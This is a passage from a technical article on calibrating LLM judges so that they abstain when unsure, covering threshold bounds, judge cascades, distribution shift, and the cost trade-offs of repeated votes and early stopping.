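| All | 500 | 100% | 115 | 77% | 25.6% |

The last column allows for luck in the sample, as explained below.

### Why counted votes move coverage in steps

With counted votes, the user has only a few thresholds to choose from. A single vote always has a share of 1, so it can't separate items. Three votes on two possible verdicts give a share of 2/3 or 1, and five give 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In the table, coverage can only be 40%, 60% or 100%.

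The effect of a threshold also depends on the number of votes, N. If each vote independently goes to A with probability 0.9, three votes are unanimous 73% of the time, five votes 59% and nine votes 39%. A rule that accepts only unanimous votes therefore becomes stricter as N grows, so a user who changes N has to choose the threshold again.

Averaged probabilities don't move in steps as vote shares do, because they can take almost any value between 0.5 and 1. They also let Jung and colleagues abstain at N = 1, since a single call per item can return a probability of 0.58 for one item and 0.97 for another.

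The steps may reduce coverage in practice. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues applied Jung and colleagues' thresholding method to counted votes from five simulated annotators, allowing 10% disagreement on MT-Bench. Coverage was between 17% and 23% for four judges. They explain that only the unanimous group could pass. However, the calibration errors they report for such votes suggest that this group was much larger than 23% of items, so the steps may not fully explain the low coverage. Their own method covered 25% to 54%, but it also swaps the answer order and gives a weaker guarantee, described below.

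### Setting the threshold with labelled items

The user chooses two numbers. The permitted disagreement, α, is 1 minus the target agreement, so an 85% target means α = 0.15. The error level, δ, is the accepted probability that calibration will produce a threshold that misses the target. Jung and colleagues use δ = 0.1. Calibration then works like this:

1. List the thresholds to test, from highest to lowest, before looking at the human labels.
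2. At the highest threshold, count the calibration items that reach it (n) and the disagreements with human labels among them (k).
3. Compute an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
4. If the bound is at most α, move to the next threshold down. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

The bound in step 3 is

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

where Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n items if each has probability R of being one. R⁺ is the highest true rate at which a result this good would still occur at least 10% of the time. Statisticians know it as the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself and not an approximation.

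The calculation is simplest when there are no disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were 15%, the chance of n agreements in a row would be 0.85ⁿ, which is 10.3% for 14 items and 8.7% for 15. With δ at 0.1, a threshold therefore needs at least 15 agreeing items to pass at an 85% agreement target, 22 at a 90% target and 45 at a 95% target.

Each disagreement raises the number of items needed. For an 85% target:

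| Calibration items at or above the threshold | Disagreements allowed | Agreement needed in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 1 | 96% |
| 34 | 2 | 94% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 300 | 36 | 88% |

In the invented example, the 5–0 group passes because its bound is 13.3%. Adding the 4–1 group gives exactly 85% agreement in the sample, but the bound rises to 18.0%, so the test fails. The user therefore accepts only unanimous votes and covers 40% of items. With averaged probabilities, the scan could stop partway through the next group. If the next 40 items contained eight disagreements, the total would be 28 disagreements in 240 items. That would pass and raise coverage to 48%.

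The scan also needs to start at a threshold with at least 15 items above it, because any threshold with fewer fails automatically at this target. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tests only thresholds with at least 20 calibration items above them. This rule uses the confidence scores, not the labels, so it does not bias the test.

Even 20 items can be too few with the exact bound, because one disagreement is enough to fail. A judge that is wrong on 5% of its most confident items has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20, which would end the scan at its first step. Starting at 100 items cuts the chance of failing at the first step to about 1%.

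### What the guarantee says

Jung and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the judge's true agreement with people on the items it accepts is at least 1 − α. This probability is over random draws of the calibration set. If many users each labelled their own random sample and ran the procedure with δ = 0.1, at least 90% would get either a threshold that meets the target or no threshold.

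The guarantee covers the accepted items as a whole. A judge could agree with people on 95% of accepted writing questions and 70% of accepted mathematics questions and still meet an 85% target. A user who needs 85% agreement on mathematics has to calibrate separately on mathematics questions.

Testing many thresholds normally requires a correction, because one of them may pass by luck. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the need for one by testing the thresholds in order and stopping at the first failure. The scan can accept a threshold whose true disagreement is above α only if it mistakenly passes the first such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

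Jung and colleagues justify the order of testing by noting that the risk of disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. Kotte points out that the guarantee does not need this assumption, and the argument above does not use it. But the assumption does matter for coverage, because if disagreement is high among the most confident items and lower among less confident ones, the scan stops early and never reaches the better thresholds.

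Searching freely for the best threshold would invalidate the error guarantee. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a judge check factual answers, first from memory and then, if it is unsure, with web search results. This requires two thresholds, and they search all pairs for the one with the highest coverage. A correction for the number of pairs restores the guarantee but can sharply reduce coverage, from 82% to 5% on one set of questions with 20% error allowed. Without the correction, the average error over 100 data splits stayed within the limit, but this average does not show how often individual splits exceeded it.

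### Why poor confidence costs coverage

The theorem's guarantee holds even if confidence is poorly calibrated or uninformative. If confidence were random, disagreement would be about the same at every threshold, so a judge that is wrong 22% of the time would almost always fail the test at α = 0.15. It would then abstain on every item, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the judge useless.

A better measure of confidence increases coverage even when the verdicts stay the same. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* measured coverage on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with 10% error allowed. The standard confidence measure, based on token probabilities, gave 4% coverage. A version of the judge fine-tuned to predict its own mistakes raised this to 44%. Average error stayed within the limit in both cases.

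The vote share from plain self-voting may be a particularly poor measure of whether a verdict is correct. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues sampled two Qwen2.5 judges five times per item at temperature 0.7. On five of six combinations of judge and benchmark, the vote share ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones no better than chance. However, voting raised accuracy on MT-Bench to 84%, compared with 74% to 77% for two calls with the answers swapped. Resampling usually gains far less, so the two setups may differ in other ways.

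Even perfect confidence can't always give full coverage. At best, a judge would abstain only on its wrong verdicts. If its overall disagreement rate is μ, Kotte shows that it must still abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all items. GPT-4-turbo disagreed with people on about 22% of items in Jung and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, so an 85% target requires it to skip at least 8%. Any abstention beyond that comes from imperfect confidence and from the safety margin in the bound. This makes a useful first check, since it needs only an estimate of the judge's overall accuracy.

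### Extending the guarantee to a cascade

Jung and colleagues calibrate the judges of a cascade in order, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Divide δ by the number of judges. With three judges and δ = 0.1, each gets about 0.033.
2. Set the first judge's threshold on the whole calibration set.
3. Remove the calibration items that this judge would accept.
4. Set the next judge's threshold on the remaining items, and continue until the last judge.

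When a new item arrives, the first judge whose confidence reaches its own threshold decides the label. If none does, the cascade abstains.

The probability that at least one judge misses the target is at most the sum of the judges' individual probabilities, which is δ. If every judge meets the target on the items it accepts, the cascade does too, because its disagreement rate is a weighted average of theirs. Calibrating one judge at a time also avoids a search over combinations of thresholds.

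A smaller δ makes each test harder to pass. With three judges and an 85% target, a threshold with no disagreements needs 21 items instead of 15. Later judges also have fewer calibration items, only the ones that earlier judges found difficult. At an 85% target on Chatbot Arena, based on the published shares, about 425 of an initial 500 items would remain for the second judge and 240 for the third.

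The next stage can use the same model. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Qwen3-8B covered 5% of HotpotQA items from memory with 20% error allowed. Asking the model whether its first verdict was right raised coverage only to 7%, while giving it search results raised coverage to 74%. But the same search prompt without any results reached 57%, so about three-quarters of the gain came from changing the prompt rather than from the evidence.

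### Results with three judges

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, with a target agreement of 85% on Chatbot Arena and 90% on the TL;DR summaries. They split the data at random 1,000 times, using 500 items for calibration each time. The success rate is the share of these splits in which agreement on the test items reached the target.

| Method | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Chatbot Arena: success rate | TL;DR: coverage | TL;DR: success rate |
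|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence at least equal to the target | 95.2% | 0.1% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cascade, confidence at least equal to the target | 79.7% | 0.3% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, uncorrected threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, uncorrected threshold | 40.5% | 57.2% | 9.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, uncorrected threshold | 60.9% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
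| Cascade with the exact bound | 63.2% | 91.0% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Treating confidence as the probability of agreement fails badly because the judges are overconfident. An uncorrected threshold is the lowest one at which agreement in the calibration set meets the target. It makes no allowance for sampling error, so GPT-4-turbo misses the target in about half the runs. The cascade with the exact bound meets the target in slightly more than the guaranteed 90% of runs.

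The conference-review version of the paper reports that agreement on Chatbot Arena ranged from 84.3% to 87.3% across runs, so the worst run missed the target by less than a percentage point.

The coverage figures are a less fair comparison. On Chatbot Arena, Mistral-7B on its own covers no items with an uncorrected threshold, yet as the first judge in the cascade it decides about 15% of all items under a stricter test. This could not happen if both setups used the same confidence scores. The single-judge baselines probably use plain token probabilities instead of simulated annotators, so some of the cascade's coverage comes from better confidence scores, and the table can't show how much comes from combining judges.

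GPT-4-turbo gave 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts on Chatbot Arena, covering about 11% of all items. But the cascade ran it on about 48% of all items, because the items left unjudged had also reached GPT-4-turbo.

On Auto-J, a benchmark that allows ties, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 63.2% of the time when it judged every item. The cascade met an 80% agreement target in 90.2% of runs, but it judged only 42.6% of items.

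The cascade tends to skip items that people also find difficult. Jung and colleagues tested this with a 90% target on the 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons that had several human labels. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the majority label on accepted items, compared with 81.5% on skipped ones. Accepted and skipped items did not differ significantly in the relative length of the two answers or in how many words the answers shared. The cascade's high agreement with people on accepted items is therefore partly due to people agreeing more with each other on those items.

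### When new items differ from the calibration items

The theorem assumes that calibration items and new items are independent draws from the same source. This assumption often fails, because people calibrate a judge on outputs from existing models and then use it on outputs from new ones.

Jung and colleagues tested this case by dividing the Chatbot Arena data so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and test sets:

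| Target agreement | Coverage, same chatbots | Coverage, new chatbots | Success rate, new chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 79.1% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 63.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 48.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The success rate stayed above 90%, but the cascade lost a third of its coverage at the 90% target. The change between the two sets was mild, because the questions still came from the same website and the researchers assigned chatbots to the sets at random, so neither set was systematically harder.

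Larger changes do break the guarantee. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues calibrated four judges on one benchmark, allowing up to 10% disagreement with people, and tested them on another. Disagreement was 8% to 12% between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, but 15% to 20% when the judges were calibrated on RewardBench, where they are more accurate, and tested on either of the others. This failure can't be detected from coverage. With a threshold from RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 98% of Chatbot Arena items and disagreed with people on 20% of those.

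Kotte found failures in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. The tasks were question answering, classification and extracting names from text rather than judging, but the calibration method is closely related.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate, which *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* recommends after any change to the task, the judge or the model under evaluation. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests tracking the thresholds on recent data and recalibrating when they drift too far. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which covers LLM decision models more generally, combines automatic detection of such changes with a separate guarantee for each type of data. All of these eventually require fresh labels, because confidence scores alone can't show that people have started to disagree with the judge more often.

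### A weaker guarantee with more coverage

Several newer methods promise less in return for higher coverage. Badshah and colleagues' rule in *SCOPE* accepts the lowest confidence threshold for which

k ≤ α · n − 1

With α = 0.15 and 300 items, this allows 44 disagreements, while the exact bound allows 36. When there are no disagreements, this requires only seven items, while the exact bound requires 15.

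The rule guarantees that disagreement is at most α on average over calibration sets, but not for any one set. With 10% disagreement allowed, Skywork-Critic, a model trained for judging, averaged 9.8% on MT-Bench with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across random splits, so close to half of those splits probably exceeded 10%. An average guarantee suits someone who recalibrates often and cares about the long run, but someone who calibrates once and then judges a million items has more reason to accept the tradeoffs of the stronger guarantee.

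Both kinds of guarantee depend on the quality of the labels. Badshah and colleagues flipped some calibration labels at random. For Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena, flipping 5% of labels cut coverage from 58% to 33%, and flipping 10% cut it to 6%. Disagreement with the original labels also fell, from 10% to 2%, because the rule counted wrong labels as judge errors and became too strict. With 10% of labels flipped, even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 10% of the time. Random annotator mistakes therefore reduce coverage unnecessarily, but a bias shared by the annotators and the judge would go undetected, because the guarantee covers only agreement with the labels.

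More labels tighten the bound, which recovers some coverage. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which uses the exact bound at δ = 0.05, coverage on HotpotQA at an allowed error of 20% rose from 55% with 200 calibration items to 70% with 500, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500. On an easier set of trivia questions, coverage was already 96% with 200 items.

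## What more simulated annotators add to coverage, and at what price

Asking more simulated annotators about each item also raises coverage. This takes only a few more labelled examples, but it multiplies the number of calls. On Chatbot Arena, with an 85% target, Jung and colleagues found that going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost.

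### From one simulated annotator to five

The experiment used the same three-judge cascade as before (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo), with N simulated annotators for each judge. For comparison, Jung and colleagues ran GPT-4-turbo on every item with the same prompts, without letting it abstain. The results are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| N | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: human agreement | Cascade: success rate | Cascade: cost | GPT-4 on every item: human agreement | GPT-4 on every item: cost |
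|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% | 0.655 | 77.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 1.288 | 78.2% | 2 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 85.5% | 90.3% | 1.920 | 78.1% | 3 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 91.0% | 2.849 | 78.5% | 5 |

A cost of 1 is the price of calling GPT-4 once on every item. The costs include only OpenAI's models, so calls to Mistral-7B count as free. The conference-review version gives the same figures.

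The success rate is about 90% for every N, because the calibration procedure protects the target however good or bad the confidence scores are. More simulated annotators can therefore help mainly by raising coverage. For 1,000 items, with one GPT-4 call as the unit of cost, the table works out as follows:

| N | Items judged | Disagreements with the human label | Total cost | Cost per judged item | Cost per item added since the row above |
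|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 609 | 90 | 655 | 1.1 | – |
| 2 | 615 | 88 | 1,288 | 2.1 | 106 |
| 3 | 621 | 90 | 1,920 | 3.1 | 105 |
| 5 | 632 | 90 | 2,849 | 4.5 | 84 |

Going from one simulated annotator to five adds 23 judged items and costs 2,194 more units, or about 95 GPT-4 calls per extra item. The average cost per judged item makes this extra coverage look cheaper than it is, because it also spreads the extra spending over the 609 items that one simulated annotator already covered.

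A person could label those 23 items instead. Jung and colleagues paid their human annotators $15 an hour. If a comparison takes two minutes, a label costs 50 cents at that rate, so the extra calls would be cheaper only if a GPT-4 call cost less than about half a cent.

This calculation slightly understates the benefit of the larger N, because human agreement also rose, from 85.2% to 85.8%. The cascade judged 23 more items without adding any disagreements. A user could trade that extra agreement for coverage by choosing a slightly lower target. Judging by how coverage changes between the 80% and 85% targets, this would add about two more points of coverage. Each extra item would then take about 50 calls, which is still a lot.

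The gain in coverage is uncertain because the published results have no error bars. Averaging over 1,000 splits removes most of the random variation from the choice of calibration items, but every split draws on the same 5,200 comparisons. The averaging therefore doesn't show how much the results would change with different comparisons or with different labelled examples in the prompts. A different set of five examples might have moved coverage at N = 1 by half a point or more, as much as adding an annotator did.

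### What the 40% saving is measured against

Jung and colleagues say that the cascade reduces API cost by 40% compared with GPT-4 without abstention. Their comparison gives GPT-4 the same number of simulated annotators as the cascade. Against a single GPT-4 call per item, only the cascade with N = 1 is cheaper:

| N | Compared with GPT-4 at the same N | Compared with one GPT-4 call per item |
|---|---|---|
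| 1 | 34% cheaper | 34% cheaper |
| 2 | 36% cheaper | 29% more expensive |
| 3 | 36% cheaper | 92% more expensive |
| 5 | 43% cheaper | 185% more expensive |

A single call is the more natural comparison, because making five calls barely improves a judge that never abstains. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose by only 0.7 percentage points between N = 1 and N = 5. On 1,000 items, that is seven more matches with the human label for 4,000 more calls. Few people would pay for that, so a saving measured against five calls means little.

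Even the 34% saving depends on the prompt. The GPT-4 baseline used the same prompt as the cascade, so each of its calls presumably included five labelled examples. If each example is about as long as the item itself, a GPT-4 call without the examples would process roughly a sixth of the text. The cascade could then cost more than that call even at N = 1, though it would still provide a threshold that meets the 85% target, which the call alone does not.

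The cascade's cost grows a little more slowly than N. The total cost divided by N is 0.655 for one simulated annotator and 0.570 for five, probably because better confidence scores let the cheaper judges settle more items. At N = 5, GPT-4 ran on about 48% of items, and the published costs imply that a GPT-3.5 call cost about 0.11 of a GPT-4 call. At that price, GPT-4 must have run on about 55% of items at N = 1. But each item that reaches GPT-4 at N = 5 needs five calls instead of one, which easily outweighs the reduction in the number of items.

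### Later measurements

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* provides a second comparison, although it does not vary N directly. Its cascades use either five simulated annotators or one chosen at random, again with an 85% target, 500 calibration items and 1,000 splits. The first cascade consists of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the second consists of Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows coverage.

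| Dataset | First cascade, N = 1 | First cascade, N = 5 | Second cascade, N = 1 | Second cascade, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 33.2% | 34.1% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 34.2% | 31.0% | 45.4% | 42.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 49.5% | 51.8% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| TL;DR | 41.5% | 45.8% | 52.9% | 58.9% |

Using five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage by an average of 1.6 percentage points, with changes ranging from −3.2 to +6.0. With the first cascade on Chatbot Arena, the gain was 2.3 points, the same as in Jung and colleagues' experiment.

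Some of these figures deserve little weight. On random splits, the calibration procedure should meet the target in about 90% of runs. The first cascade did so on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, but it met the target in only about 73% of runs on TL;DR and fewer than 50% on HH-RLHF. The second cascade met the target in at most 75% of runs on any dataset, with either one or five simulated annotators. The cases that fell short must violate some assumption behind the guarantee. In the two cases where the guarantee held, the gains were 0.9 and 2.3 points.

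The same experiments give reason to doubt that simulated annotators raise coverage compared with a plain call. With the first cascade on Chatbot Arena, the judges' plain probabilities gave 56.2% coverage, against 51.8% for five simulated annotators. On AlpacaEval, the figures were 37.6% and 34.1%. The plain probabilities met the target slightly less often, in 87% of runs on both datasets instead of 90% to 91%, so part of their higher coverage may come from thresholds that were too lenient. But they required only a fifth as many calls, with much shorter prompts.

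The paper's trained confidence estimator increased coverage more than extra annotators did. On Chatbot Arena, it raised coverage from 51.8% to 56.4%, with a success rate of 92.7%. However, it needs 155 calls to each judge that sees an item, instead of five. For the first judge alone, 1,000 items require 150,000 additional calls, or about 3,300 for each of the 46 extra items judged. Those calls go to a small model, Llama3-8B, but they would have to be very cheap to justify the gain.

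### Why coverage rises slowly

An item's confidence depends on how the LLM tends to judge it and on which labelled examples happen to be in the prompt. Averaging more simulated annotators reduces the effect of the examples but doesn't change the LLM's underlying tendency.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and changing the examples moves a judge's probability for a verdict up or down with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the variation is roughly normal and independent between annotators, these are the chances that three items reach the threshold:

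| Average probability over many sets of examples | Accepted with N = 1 | Accepted with N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.78 | 37% | 23% |
| 0.60 | Less than 0.1% | Almost 0% |

The first item gains a little from averaging, and the second is less likely to pass by chance. The third is doubtful because the judge has no strong preference, and more votes only make that clearer. With an unlimited number of simulated annotators, the confidence for this item would settle at 0.60.

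At a fixed threshold, averaging can lower coverage as easily as raise it. When the threshold is calibrated, coverage rises only if the accepted items contain fewer errors, because calibration can then choose a lower threshold. Coverage rises slowly if the ranking barely improves, and in the earlier comparison, going from one to five simulated annotators raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on average.

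With perfect confidence scores, GPT-4 alone could cover more than 91% of items at this target. The four extra annotators closed less than a tenth of the gap between the cascade's coverage at N = 1 and that figure.

Under this explanation, the second annotator should bring about 1.4 of the 2.3 points gained, because averaging two annotators halves the random variance, and adding the next three removes less than that. Instead, the second annotator added 0.6 points, and each later one added about the same. These differences are probably too small to interpret, but they also mean that the experiment does not show where coverage levels off. Neither paper tested more than five annotators.

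Votes that reveal a different weakness in the judge may help more than additional simulated annotators. In tests by Badshah and colleagues, two calls with the answer order swapped usually ranked items better than five simulated annotators did. Swapping the order exposes verdicts that depend on the answers' position, and the judge may repeat those verdicts whichever set of labelled examples it is given.

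### Target agreement and choice of judges

Changing the target affects coverage far more than changing N does. Jung and colleagues also ran the cascade at an 80% target with N = 1, and tested a weaker cascade without GPT-4, made up of Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B (a larger open-weight model from the same company) and GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Setting | Coverage | Human agreement | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
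| 85% target, with GPT-4, N = 1 | 60.9% | 85.2% | 0.655 |
| 85% target, with GPT-4, N = 5 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 2.849 |
| 80% target, with GPT-4, N = 1 | 77.6% | 80.2% | 0.215 |
| 80% target, without GPT-4 | 68.3% | 80.3% | 0.126 |

Lowering the target by five points reduced the cost and added 16.7 points of coverage, about seven times the gain from four extra simulated annotators. At the 80% target, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage by only 1.5 points, from 77.6% to 79.1%.

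A lower target saves money because cheap judges can settle more items without GPT-4. With five simulated annotators, lowering the target from 85% to 80% raised the share of all items decided by Mistral-7B from 15% to 32% and cut the share that reached GPT-4 from 48% to 30%.

The extra verdicts are much less reliable, however. On 1,000 items at the 85% target, the cascade with N = 1 judged 609 and matched the human label on about 519. At the 80% target, it judged 776 and matched on about 622. Only about 103 of the 167 additional verdicts, or 62%, matched the human label, and guessing would score 50%. This may be acceptable for comparing two chatbots over thousands of items, but probably not when each label needs to be right.

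The reported cost of 0.215 also looks too low. The cascade left 22.4% of items unjudged, and an item can go unjudged only after it has been sent to GPT-4. If those items were of average length, running GPT-4 on them would cost 0.224, before counting any item that GPT-4 judged or any call to GPT-3.5. The published shares for N = 5 suggest a cost of about 0.4 for each simulated annotator. On that estimate, lowering the target cuts the cost by about 40%, while the reported figures imply 67%.

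The 0.126 for the weaker cascade does not match the earlier costs either, because at about 0.11 per call, GPT-3.5 would have cost less than that even if it had judged every item. The figure may include paid calls to Mixtral, or the two experiments may have used different prices. In either case, both cascades at the 80% target are clearly cheaper than the one at 85%.

Adding a strong judge also increases coverage at a much lower cost per item than adding simulated annotators. At the 80% target, the cascade with GPT-4 judged 93 more items per 1,000 than the one without it. Based on the reported costs, each additional item cost about as much as one GPT-4 call. If the true cost of the stronger cascade was 0.4, each cost about as much as three calls, far below the 95 calls per item for extra simulated annotators.

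The exact ratios depend on 2024 models and prices, but Badshah and colleagues found similarly large effects with other judges in *SCOPE*. Their method uses two calls per item and guarantees the target only on average. These are their coverage figures on MT-Bench:

| Target agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 85% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 80% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
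| 75% | 99.1% | 100% |

At a 90% target, using the larger judge adds 30 points of coverage, while lowering the smaller judge's target to 85% adds 31. A larger judge does not always increase coverage. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both covered about 50% of MT-Bench at the 90% target, even though the 32B model was more accurate when it judged every item.

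## How to spend a fixed judging budget

Providers charge by the token, and two calls to the same model can differ in price by a factor of 80. The comparisons so far assume that every call costs the same.

### What a vote costs in tokens

The price of a call is

cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

where each quantity is a number of tokens. Output includes any reasoning the model writes before its verdict. Cached input is text at the start of the prompt that the provider has recently processed and kept. The cache holds the processed prompt, not the answer, so repeated calls can still return different verdicts.

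In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. Writing text to the cache for 30 minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens. Suppose the instructions, question and two answers take 2,000 tokens, a set of five labelled examples takes 10,000, a bare verdict takes 10 and a verdict with reasoning takes 2,000. At these prices, 1,000 items cost:

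| Method | One vote | Five votes, no caching | Five votes, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-voting, bare verdict | $4.10 | $20.50 | $6.30 |
| Simulated annotators, bare verdict | $5.10 (examples cached) | $120.50 | $25.50 |
| Self-voting, with reasoning | $24.00 | $120.00 | $105.80 |

Self-voting can reuse the whole prompt because every call on an item sends the same text. Each bare verdict after the first costs 0.03 cents, so five votes cost about 1.5 times as much as one.

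With simulated annotators, the model can reuse only its processing of the examples. Each annotator's examples stay the same from item to item, so they go first in the prompt and the new item goes last. The item follows different text in each of the five prompts, so the model has to process it again each time. Five votes therefore cost five times as much as one.

Caching saves little on a judge that reasons at length, because every vote needs new reasoning. Output makes up about 95% of the $105.80 in the last row. At these prices, the output of an uncached call costs more than the input once it has more than a fifth as many tokens.

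Some reasoning judges write much less than that. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort for $12.18 per 1,000 judgments. Another judge's cost on the same items implies about 1,050 input tokens per item, so input probably accounted for roughly $10 of the $12.18.

Higher reasoning effort costs more because it uses more tokens at the same price per token, according to OpenAI's rate card for ChatGPT Enterprise. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, high effort doubled the cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash without changing the study's conclusions about accuracy. Sending the whole rubric in one call, instead of making one call per criterion, cut the cost of Gemini and of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 45%.

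Users who can wait for results can also save money with batch requests. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount on their input and output, which can be combined with the discount for cached text. The same budget would then pay for twice as many votes per item, or twice as many items.

### More votes or more items

Often the user wants an average over many items, such as how often one chatbot beats another, and does not need every label to be right. Let a be the cost of obtaining an item, including the cost of running the systems under test, and c the cost of one judge call. Let B be the variance between items in the judge's long-run average score, and W the average variance between votes on the same item. With m items and N votes on each, the variance of the overall average is

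B/m + W/(m·N)

and the total cost is m·(a + c·N). Multiplying the two removes m:

variance × cost = (a + c·N)·(B + W/N) = aB + cW + cBN + aW/N

For a fixed budget, the best N makes this product as small as possible. Only the last two terms depend on N, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

N = √(aW / cB)

In whole numbers, going from N votes to N + 1 is worthwhile as long as N(N + 1) is below aW/cB.

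If items are free, a is zero and one vote per item is best. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time on every item, and that verdict favours each chatbot on half the items. Then W = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B = 0.4² = 0.16. With 1,000 calls, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 items judged once each and 3.0 points for 200 items judged five times each.

The best number of votes per item is higher when items are expensive. If each item requires a $1 run of an AI agent and a judge call costs two cents, the formula gives N = 5.3, and five is the best whole number. On the same budget, five votes per item reduce the variance by 23% compared with one vote. Three votes reduce it by 21%, so finding the exact optimum has little benefit.

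Some providers return several completions from one request and charge for the input only once. The cost of processing the prompt then does not grow with N, so it also belongs in a. With the 2,000-token prompt and bare verdicts from the first table, this makes the best N about five, even when the item itself is free. If the judge's token probabilities are available, however, a single call gives the average that bare verdicts sampled at temperature 1 would approach as N grows.

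Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, reaches a very different split because he estimates the average flip rate, or how often a vote differs from the model's usual answer. For m items with N calls each, he bounds the expected squared error of the estimate by

1/(8m) + 1/(πN) + 1/(2mN)

With T calls in total, the bound is smallest at m = √(πT/8) and N = √(8T/π), so both grow with the square root of the budget. For 1,000 calls, this is about 20 items with 50 votes each.

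The difference arises because too few votes per item bias the estimated flip rate downward. A single vote always agrees with itself, so one vote per item would make any judge look perfectly consistent. If a judge splits 60–40 on an item, its true flip rate is 0.4, but three votes give an average estimate of 0.24. Adding items does not remove this error, which is why the second term in Nowak's bound contains N but not m. Yagubyan's 29 questions with 50 votes each are close to Nowak's split. Someone who only needs to know how often two votes disagree can avoid the bias by calling the judge twice on many items.

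### Stopping when the result is clear

When each label matters, a user can save calls by stopping early. In a five-vote majority with two possible verdicts, voting can stop once one verdict has three votes, because the remaining votes can't change the label. This takes 3.3 calls on average if the judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, and 4.1 if it splits 50–50.

The first three calls can go out together, since the vote can't be decided with fewer. The remaining calls have to wait for results, which makes early stopping slower and awkward to combine with batch discounts. When the prompt is cached, early stopping also saves a smaller share of the cost than of the calls, because the skipped calls are the cheap ones. At 90%, it saves 34% of the calls, but in the examples above it cuts the bill by 32% for the judge that reasons and by only 8% for bare verdicts.

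Other rules stop before the label is certain. Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method by Aggarwal and colleagues, stops sampling once the leading answer is likely enough to be the model's most common one. With two possible verdicts, the method starts by treating every split between them as equally likely. A 3–0 lead then means a 93.75% probability that the leader is the judge's usual verdict, and a 4–0 lead means 96.9%. A user who requires 95% would stop at 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2.

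Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, add information from earlier, similar items. With two possible verdicts, suppose the judge gives its usual verdict with a known probability p, but the user does not know which verdict that is. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. Only the lead matters, and the user stops when it reaches

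ln[(1 − δ)/δ] / ln[p/(1 − p)], rounded up

where δ is the accepted chance of choosing the less common verdict. For δ = 0.05, the rule gives:

| Probability of the usual verdict | Lead needed | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4 | 9.3 |
| 60% | 8 | 37 |
| 55% | 15 | 136 |

Any practical version therefore needs a maximum number of calls. It also needs a realistic estimate of p. If the user assumes p is 90% but it is actually 60% for an item, stopping at a lead of two finds the usual verdict only 69% of the time.

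The exact calculation quickly becomes slow when there are more than two possible answers. Huang and colleagues count the two most common answers separately and group the rest, and they prove that this needs no more samples than the exact rule as the required confidence approaches 100%. For a judge that can answer A, B or tie, the shortcut loses no information, because the group of remaining answers contains only one verdict.

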